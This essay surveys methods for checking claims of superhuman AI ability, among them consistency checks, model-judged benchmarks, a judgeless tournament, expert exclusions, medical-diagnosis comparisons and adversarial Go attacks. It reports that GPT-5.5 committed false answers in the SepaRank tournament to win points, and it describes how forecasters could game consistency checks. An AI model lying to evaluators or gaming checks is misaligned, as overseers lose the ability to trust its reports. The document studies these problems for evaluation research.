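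Anthropic's work on lattices, the grid-like structures behind much of the newer cryptography, is less alarming so far. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. At the sizes used in practice, the algorithm needs far more computation than earlier attacks. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, which the original trapdoor test of quantumness relies on.

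So the results on elliptic curves are relevant to many deployed proof systems, while SNARGs that rely only on hash functions are unaffected for now. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI told its researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. The instruction is sensible, but if the companies with the strongest models stop looking for attacks or keep them secret, the absence of published attacks is weaker evidence that a proof system is safe.

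Statistical soundness avoids the problem. The 2/101 in the sum-check example comes from counting the points where two lines can meet, and a more intelligent AI cannot increase that number. The slower versions of Chen and colleagues' protocol have the same kind of guarantee, and so does Guan and colleagues' protocol, as long as the verifier can rewind the AI.

The judge still has to keep her challenges secret until she asks them, as the line 63*x* + 24 showed. Ordinary software generates "random" numbers with a formula, and an AI that could predict the formula's output would know the challenges in advance. A careful judge would take her numbers from a physical source instead, such as dice or electronic noise.

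## What can be learned when there is neither a proof nor a known answer?

A secret challenge only helps a judge who can check the reply. If an AI estimates the chance of a war before 2050, it can't prove its estimate, the judge has no known answer to compare it with, and waiting to see what happens would take too long. The judge can still look for contradictions between the AI's answers, have other AIs challenge them, or ask experts which answers they can rule out.

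### Looking for contradictions

Suppose an AI gives a team a 30% chance of winning a tournament and a 20% chance of reaching the final. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a team has to reach the final to win. A judge can see this without knowing anything about the team. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general method. The judge separately asks the AI questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether its answers are related that way. If they aren't, at least one is wrong, though the judge can't tell which.

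Fluri and colleagues started with chess because chess programs are already superhuman. Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). The rating should stay the same if White and Black swap places. In 400,000 positions from a database of games, the ratings before and after the swap differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases, and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%, or about 40 positions.

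Other checks found more failures. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, but it changed Leela's rating of the position by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. The rating should also stay about the same after Leela plays the move it recommends. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move, but its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0 after that move.

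Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random testing also understates the problem. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for bad cases, it found up to nine times as many severe ones as random testing did.

A failed check shows that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show that the system lacks superhuman ability. Leela still beats every human player, and a grandmaster's ratings of 400,000 positions would probably contain far more contradictions.

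Passing the checks proves even less, because a program that rated every position 0 would pass all of them. Consistency checks have completeness but almost no soundness, because unlike sum-check they don't end with a value that the judge computes herself.

### Forecasts that add up

The method suits forecasts because the rules of probability connect many questions. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and counted a contradiction as large if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

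| Check | GPT-3.5: large contradictions | GPT-4: large contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 53% | 11% |
| The same question in different words | 31% | 13% |
| Quantities that can only move one way, such as world records | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A | 69% | 59% |

Both models are long out of date, so the pattern matters more than the rates. The newer model did much better on the simple checks but only a little better on the hardest one. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer the two together. Its failure rate fell from 11% to 3% on opposites but rose from 13% to 17% on reworded questions, and it didn't improve on Bayes' rule. A system can apparently get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general.

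The same method works for legal decisions. When GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, it refused 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found a better way to measure how bad a contradiction is. They treat the AI's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit that a clever bettor could lock in whatever happens. If the AI gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *r*, the guaranteed profit is

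−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

This is 0 when *p* and *r* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing. For 0.89 and 0.01, which also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, it is about 0.057. The larger value is reasonable because an event with an 11% chance is eleven times as likely as one with a 1% chance, so confusing the two is a bigger mistake than confusing 40% with 50%.

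They ran ten checks of this kind. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the one on opposites in more than half of the cases.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether consistent forecasters are more accurate, using questions whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The most informative check requires the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, to equal the chance of both. Across the forecasters they tested, the size of the contradictions on this check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score for questions from forecasting websites, and at 0.71 for questions based on news articles. Error rates on a general exam correlated at only 0.55 and 0.38, so this check gave information that an ordinary test of ability did not.

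The check on opposites was much less useful. Its correlation was 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second, where the forecasters with worse contradictions tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited selection of forecasters and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

The checks are also easy to cheat. Answering 50% to every question passes several of them, including the one on opposites. A forecaster could pass all ten by treating a very detailed novel set in 2028 as a history book, giving a probability of 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything that doesn't. Its forecasts would never contradict one another, but most of the interesting ones would be wrong.

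Paleka and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they built a forecaster that corrects its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. They warn that training an AI to be consistent could weaken the link between consistency and accuracy. They also published 3,000 checks on questions whose answers will be known by the end of 2028, so people will then be able to test whether the link holds over several years.

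### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

A contradiction is one kind of mistake that a judge can confirm without knowing the right answer. A false step in a long proof is another, if someone points to it. Marro and colleagues rely on this in critique-resilient benchmarking, their method for the post-comprehension regime. An answer counts as correct unless a rival model can name a specific error that holds up. The models write the questions too:

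1. One model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for a fault in the question or the answer. If even one objection holds up, the organisers throw the question out.
3. A second model answers the question.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or names an error in it.
5. If it names an error, the two models argue for up to five turns each. The other models then vote, and if they don't all agree, a human decides.

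A model can also object that an answer leaves out too much to be checked. This stops an answerer from winning with an answer nobody can follow.

To turn the results into ratings, Marro and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from wins and losses much as chess ratings do. The chance that an answerer succeeds is

1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)),

where β is the answerer's strength, α is the author's skill at writing hard questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If β equals α + δ, the chance is 50%. If it is larger by 1, the chance is 73%. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the results, so no human has to judge how hard a question is.

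The experiment covered eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions, which gave 2,464 pairings of a question with an answerer, and 1,897 of these remained after the second step. The answerer won 65% of them. Four models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale) ranked highest, and GPT-3.5 ranked last. The ranking agreed well with results on three human-written mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Ratings calculated from four fifths of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answerer would win.

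Humans had less influence on these results than the design suggests. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers, which no one else examined. They disputed another 618, but the judging models settled nearly all of those by unanimous vote and left 44 for people. Including trial runs and objections to questions, people ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours. The method therefore needs little human work, but its ratings mostly reflect language models' judgments of one another's mathematics.

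Marro and colleagues found that the ratings hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the humans as final judges. They take this as a sign that people could go on judging models much stronger than themselves. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because so few results depended on the final judge. They also report that the weak models usually agreed with the humans on individual claims, which is better evidence. (In one example they print, however, GPT-3.5 sided with the defender on the grounds that the defender had admitted its errors.)

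An AI can pass this test by making mistakes that its rivals don't notice. If seven rivals each have an even chance of spotting a flaw, and their failures are independent, the chance that all seven miss it is under 1%. If they all learned the same misconception, that chance could be close to 100%. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a small case in which an expensive model, judging computer code, praised a bug because it shared the misconception behind it, about how to treat intervals that touch. The expensive model solved the task itself in only one of three attempts, while a cheaper model, which wasn't misled by the bug, solved it in all three.

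A stronger critic is not always safer, and training several critics on similar data reduces the benefit of having more than one. The difficulty is greatest for a system far ahead of the rest, since it may make mistakes that only it could find. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer is "correct" only relative to the available critics, and that stronger critics may later overturn it. One remedy is to keep the answers and have each new generation of critics recheck them.

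### A tournament without a judge

Han and colleagues, who objected to planted secrets, wanted to do without a judge. Earlier tournaments had avoided needing a judge by using only questions that a computer can check. In SKATE (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), for instance, language models set verifiable tasks for one another. Han and colleagues' tournament, SepaRank, also allows questions that nobody can check.

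In each round, one model generates a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Several other models then estimate the probability that the committed answer is yes. The first model's reward is larger when these estimates are more spread out. *Measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, gives the reward as four times their variance. For example, the reward is 0.61 if three models give 90% and two give 10%, and 0 if all five give the same estimate.

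Under this rule, the question "What number am I thinking of?" earns no reward, because sensible models can only guess and so all report the same probability. The same is true of asking for the factors of a huge number that no one can factor. Han and colleagues hoped that a question would earn a reward only if some models could answer it and others couldn't.

Each model that answers loses points equal to the squared gap between its probability and the committed answer, so a probability of 50% always loses 0.25 points. The final ranking gives equal weight to asking and answering.

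*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, the researchers' own account of the experiment, reports ten games of 20 rounds each with 11 models from five companies. The models asked questions in plain English in one version, and in the other they wrote short programs that output 0 or 1 and committed to one of those outputs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions. GPT-4o-mini came last with an average loss of 0.388, which is worse than it would have done by answering 50% every time.

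The ranking agreed closely with existing benchmarks. Its correlation was 0.94 with an average of their scores, 0.91 with the science test GPQA Diamond and 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The correlation was lower for some mathematics tests, such as AIME, a school competition, where it was 0.70. With only 11 models, the true value for AIME could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9. Han and colleagues call their results preliminary.

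In the version with programs, the models committed to the program's real output 87% of the time, but they scored 2.4 times as much on a question when they lied by committing to a wrong one. A false answer divides the other models into those that work out what the program does and those that suspect a trick. GPT-5.5 had the highest score and also committed to false answers most often, 41% of the time according to the summary. It sometimes used the same kind of program twice, once with a true answer and once with a false one.

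Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, committed to the true answer 97.5% of the time and put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, which made its questions easy. It ranked third at answering but fifth overall in this version. Readers who took the overall ranking as a measure of intelligence would have underrated the model because it was helpful.

Other tricks create disagreement without any difference in ability. One question was whether the reader's own player name was on a list of five, so the right answer depended on who was reading. The models could see earlier rounds and copied questions that had worked. According to the summary, repeats rose from 3% of the plain-English questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

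Lying might be less effective against better opponents. In a further run, the models could see who had asked each question and had room to reason. After one model committed to "no" for "Does 2 + 2 equal 4?", Qwen 3.7-Max decided that this model was unpredictable and answered 50% to its questions from then on. If every model did this, a liar would score nothing, but its honest questions would score nothing either, and the tournament would lose information about a model that might be very capable.

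In the version with programs, the organisers could fix the problem by running each program and scoring the answers against its real output. They can't do this for questions that nobody can check, and those questions made a tournament without a judge attractive.

### Experts who can only say no

Human experts can often rule out an answer even when they don't know the right one. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

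The method is for multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the judge picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the answer. A "yes" settles the question, while a "no" rules out one wrong option, which is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones because the choice was random.

Suppose there are *K* options and the AI is right with probability *A*. When it is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(*K* − 1). The share *q* of questions on which it picks the excluded option is therefore (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1) on average, which gives

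*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

The judge can estimate an AI's accuracy without learning the answer to any of these questions. With four options, an AI that picks the excluded option 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. The formula also gives the right accuracy, 0.25, for an AI that guesses at random and so picks the excluded option 25% of the time.

An exclusion contains less information than a full answer, so the judge needs more of them. With *K* options and an accuracy of *A*, she needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* exclusions to match the precision of one full answer. This is about 3.9 for four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

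Yin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5-nano, a small model. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 300 exclusions gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key gave. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with more options per question, the average estimate was 77%, compared with 78% from the full answer key, but the estimates varied by about 12 points between runs. In a small test with company reports from 16 industries, exclusions gave an estimate of 11% and ordinary answers gave 19%. Combining exclusions with ordinary answers generally worked better than using exclusions alone.

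Yin and colleagues used answer keys to simulate the specialists' exclusions, so their specialists never made a mistake and always had an opinion. Real specialists would make mistakes, and this matters most for a very good AI. Suppose there are four options, and each specialist wrongly says "no" in one out of 20 cases where their own option is right. An AI with a true accuracy of 95% would get an estimate of about 90%, because it loses points whenever it picks a right answer that a specialist has excluded. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that biased or uncertain specialists are a problem, and point to existing methods that might correct for them.

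Experts who decline to answer could cause the opposite error. Imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks the one wrong option that looks plausible. If the specialist for that option says "I'm not sure" and the judge drops the question, the specialists exclude only implausible options. The AI never picks those, so its estimated accuracy is 100%. An AI that has learned to avoid obvious mistakes would get an inflated estimate without trying to cheat. The judge should count how often the specialists decline, and be suspicious if the AI often picks the options they are unsure about.

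The method also can't certify abilities very far beyond human ones, because a group of people could answer every question it covers. If every specialist can reliably say whether their own option is right, the judge could find the answer by asking all of them. Random selection saves most of that work and lets her judge an AI on questions too broad for any single expert.

### Why none of this certifies a superhuman AI

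The researchers had to test their methods by comparing the results with known answers wherever they could. SepaRank's correlation with exam scores shows that it can rank models on abilities that people already know how to test, but no exam can show whether it would rank two superhuman systems correctly.

The ratings also have no fixed zero. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so adding 10 to every β and every α would leave all the predicted results unchanged. No people competed in either tournament, so the winner could be far better or far worse than the best human mathematician. Letting people answer some of the questions would put them on the same scale, but the available critics would still be the only judges of whether the models' answers were correct.

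These methods are more useful for refuting a claim than for supporting one. If a company says that its model gives reliable probabilities for wars and recessions, a sceptic can refute the claim by finding a few hundred large contradictions among the forecasts, without waiting to see what happens. If she finds none, the forecasts could all be right, but forecasts that don't contradict each other can still be wrong. An estimate from exclusions does support a claim about accuracy if the experts are reliable, but only on questions that people could have answered together.

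None of the four methods shows who produced the answers, either. If a company secretly passed Marro and colleagues' questions to a team of good mathematicians, its AI would get an excellent rating.

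## Against which humans is the AI compared, and who did the work?

Even when the answers are correct, a claim of superhuman ability requires showing that people could not have produced them and that the AI did. Whether people could have produced them depends on which people are meant, and published comparisons often give little detail about them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 give a human baseline. Of those, one states how much time its participants had, and one states the resolution of their screens. Time matters because someone who sees a photograph for three seconds is a much weaker rival than someone who can study it for ten minutes.

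Other researchers have listed what a report should include. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, includes how the researchers measured human performance and whether the humans were average people or experts. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends that authors name the population, because psychologists draw too many of their participants from educated people in rich, industrialised democracies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, adds the statistical uncertainty of the human score, any important differences between the human test and the AI's, and the participants' pay. Pay matters because people paid a flat hourly rate have little reason to persist with a hard question.

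Teamwork can matter even more. Suppose five specialists can each solve a different fifth of a set of cases. Each scores 20% alone, but a team that sends every case to the right specialist scores 100%. An AI that scores 80% has a score four times as high as any one specialist's but lower than the team's.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced that a system called MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very hard medical cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal picks these cases for their difficulty and teaching value. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions,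 orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the case file answers the questions and invents plausible results for tests the file doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis.

In MAI-DxO, a single language model simulates a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a list of the most likely diseases and another who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The 21 physicians got an average of 19.9% of the cases right, while the system, with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, got 79.9% in a low-cost version and 85.5% when several panels worked in parallel.

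The arithmetic behind "four times" is correct. The AI's figures cover all 304 cases and the physicians' only the 56 most recent, but this doesn't inflate the AI's advantage, because the AI tended to do better on those 56. The grading also looks sound. Physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the grading model on five, mostly because the model had been too strict.

The comparison with physicians is weaker. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines or any other outside source, because the cases and their solutions are online. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible, which rewards speed. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They also worked alone, while the AI's best result came from several simulated panels. Nori and colleagues acknowledge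 most of these limits and ask whether the AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

Each physician did about 36 cases, and the best scored 41%. If all 21 had been equally good, luck alone would probably have lifted the highest score to about 33%. So some of them were better than average, but 41% probably overstates how good the best one was. And 21 people are too few to represent the world's best diagnosticians, who matter most for a claim that the AI exceeds *any* human.

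Microsoft improved the physician baseline in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians could now use textbooks and online references, and the researchers added a set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, without references (2025) | 79.9% | 19.9% | 60 |
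| Hard, without references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| Hard, with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| Typical emergency (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 |

Access to references closed 14 points of the 61-point gap, a little less than a quarter. On hard cases, the AI's lead fell from almost four times the physicians' rate to 2.3 times. That correction is substantial but much smaller than the one to Google's 2019 estimate, which was too high by a factor of billions. Google had extrapolated its rival's performance, whereas Microsoft tested some of its rivals.

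The emergency cases are the fairer comparison, since generalists see patients like these regularly. The 33-point gap on these cases is good evidence that the AI diagnoses better than a generalist from a text chat. It doesn't show that patients would do better with the AI, because a real doctor can also examine them, and the simulation did not follow treatment or its results.

Nobody has yet compared the system with teams of specialists. On the hard cases, the AI also cannot beat the hospital that treated the patient, because the study treats the published diagnosis as the right answer and the hospital therefore scores 100% by definition. Yet Microsoft has chosen roughly that rival for its AI. Its October announcement is called *Building Medical Superintelligence*. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news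 report, quotes Microsoft's definition of the term as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems at every stage of care. By that standard, a lead over generalists working alone is an early step.

### A forecaster that may have read the news

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The center tested the program on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The program leaned towards the right outcome on 87.7% of the questions and the Metaculus crowd did so on 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

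A more serious flaw in the test was that the program could have found reports of some outcomes. It searched for news published before each question's forecast date, but websites update old articles and search engines often get dates wrong. The researcher Danny Halawi pointed to this problem and argued that GPT-4o's training data ran later than the nonprofit had assumed. When he ran the published code on 324 other questions, it got a Brier score of 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd (lower is better).

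If the program had seen the outcomes, the journalists who reported them had done part of its work. ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking only about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that the best models had overtaken ordinary members of the public but not superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better). Extending the trend, the institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. So whether AI forecasting was superhuman in late 2025 depended on which humans it was compared with.

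### Beating a program that beats everyone

Go programs have been stronger than the best professionals for about a decade. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. It wins mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones.

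Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

The result refutes the claim that no human can beat KataGo, but not the weaker claim that its general play is superhuman, because KataGo is still far better than Pelrine at ordinary Go. Ratings such as Elo hide this distinction because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats the champion must be very good. KataGo's rating reflects its results against opponents who try to play well, whereas the attacker was optimised to find KataGo's blind spot.

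In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it against a series of new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. A judge who had tested only the old attacks would have passed programs that were still vulnerable.

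### A baseline that moves

Pelrine's wins resemble the classical attacks on quantum claims. In both cases, someone found a better method that let a rival that had seemed far behind win. But such jumps are much rarer for people than for algorithms. A new simulation program can run on thousands of processors the day after it is written, but each doctor has to be taught a new method of diagnosis, even a very good one.

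People improve, often with help from the machines that beat them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking with traditional strategies. It also suggests that people may learn faster from newer models, which can explain their choices in English.

Tools change the baseline faster than training does. References alone raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%. A doctor today could also ask a commercial AI model. Сизов reports that GPT-5, with only a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases, so a doctor who simply passed on its diagnoses would come within about four points of MAI-DxO. (She might do better by correcting its mistakes, or worse by overruling it when it was right.)

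A claim of superhuman ability can't be established if the humans may use any tool at all, because they could copy the answers of the AI being tested. The claimant therefore has to specify which tools the humans had, and exclude the system being tested. Reporting human scores both with and without other AI systems would be most informative. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object more broadly to evaluations that focus on superhuman performance without people involved.

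The claim should also include a date. Dominik Hangleiter, writing on Quantum Frontiers, requires that no classical machine can solve the task "at the time". He also requires that the quantum computer's lead grow disproportionately with the size of the problem, so that a somewhat faster classical machine would catch up only briefly. Comparisons of AI with humans rarely include a similar requirement, but they could. If an AI's lead over doctors widened steadily as cases became more complex, better textbooks would be less likely to close it.

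In one way the human baseline is harder to revisit than the classical one. Researchers in 2035 will be able to test new classical algorithms on Google's 2019 circuits, but they won't be able to recruit doctors who trained without AI. Anyone who wants to know how good unaided experts were should measure them soon. But a clear lead over unaided people should last much longer than Google's lead over classical computers did, because human abilities change slowly.

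### Why full marks say so little

Measuring the humans well doesn't help if the test is too easy. Manheim observes that language models now get perfect scores on some of the hardest tests people take, as do the best human test-takers. Such a test can't show which is better or by how much.

Suppose an exam has 40 equally hard questions, and an excellent student has a 99.3% chance of getting each one right. She gets full marks about 76% of the time. Now suppose an AI would beat her in 149 out of 150 head-to-head contests. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns differences in strength into chances of winning, gives the AI about a 99.995% chance of getting each question right and a 99.8% chance of full marks. In a single sitting, both will probably score 40 out of 40. Adding questions of the same difficulty would help tell them apart only slowly, because the exam can distinguish them only through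 the student's rare mistakes.

Full marks don't even show that the AI is as good as the student. A system that gets 40 out of 40 could still have a true error rate of several percent, while hers is 0.7%.

Manheim finds the same problem in self-driving cars. They have fewer accidents than human drivers, but for safety they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody learns how large any lead is or whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

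Exams have a further weakness as tests of AI. A human who passes a bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't cover, because the same studying taught them those things too. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns against assuming that an exam designed for people is a useful test of a fluent language model. Harder questions can measure higher levels of ability, as long as somebody can still mark the answers. After accuracy has reached 100%, speed, cost or a direct contest can measure the AI's margin over humans on tasks that allow it.

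### Solutions that were already in the library

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

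Human mathematicians had written the solutions, which were correct. GPT-5 had done something useful by locating them, which Bloom, an expert, had not managed to do. The dispute arose because "found a solution" can mean either discovering a proof or locating one.

AI systems have since proved theorems that really were open, including the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*, so the episode doesn't show what they can do now. But the same mistake can be harder to notice when a model reproduces an argument from an obscure paper in its training data without citing it, because neither the user nor the developer may recognise the source. A proof checker such as Lean can't detect the copying, because it only checks whether the proof is valid.

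### The CRISPR-like enzymes

Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its model Claude, working as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts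 and that its biology team couldn't access them, according to *The New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

The two accounts could both be true. Anthropic's statement addresses whether the Copenhagen data leaked into the search, while Mestre's preferred explanation is human guidance. The company could be right about the transcripts even if its biologists pointed the agents towards a promising family of enzymes. The biologists could have done this without knowing about the Copenhagen work, since experts in the same field often have similar hunches.

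If Mestre is right that the findings match, people had already made the discovery, so it can't show that the AI went beyond human ability, even if Claude worked without help. It could still show that Claude was remarkably fast. To establish how much of the work Claude did, outsiders would need the instructions its agents received and a complete record of when people stepped in.

### Naming the task in advance

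Hangleiter's first requirement for quantum advantage would prevent some of these arguments. The experimenter has to specify a computational task in advance, give the machine an input and program it to solve the task for that input. Otherwise almost any physical system would qualify. A waterfall, for example, would count as solving the problem of where each of its drops will land, which nobody can calculate exactly.

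The danger with AI is that a claimant can look through everything a system produced and then decide what the task was. A search for anything interesting in a DNA database will turn up something, which the claimant can then describe as the goal. If a company published its instructions, data and standard for a new discovery before the search, others could tell how much of the result came from the AI and how much from choosing what to report. The company would also have to report every attempt, because otherwise it could announce 50 tasks and publicise only the one that worked.

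This doesn't have to rule out surprising discoveries, since a company can fix the search procedure without knowing what it will find. But it isn't sufficient. The Erdős problems were on a public list before GPT-5 saw them, but nobody had checked that they were still unsolved. In a fair test, specialists would first search the literature and publish what they found, though this wouldn't uncover another team's unpublished work.

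A developer can measure what some parts of a system contribute by removing one and rerunning the test. The *Science* study did this with MAI-DxO, Microsoft's simulated panel. On the hard cases, the panel raised GPT-5's accuracy by only about four points, according to Сизов, while cutting the cost by about $3,000 per case. It raised the newer GPT-5.5's accuracy much more, from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel, so the underlying model accounts for the accuracy there.

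The same approach could help with the enzymes. Anthropic could give the September version of Claude the same databases and a bare instruction to look for unusual systems, with no biologist involved, and repeat the search several times. If the agents kept finding the enzymes, human guidance would be a less likely explanation. The test would need that exact version, cut off from the internet, because a later model, or one with internet access, may have read about the discovery.
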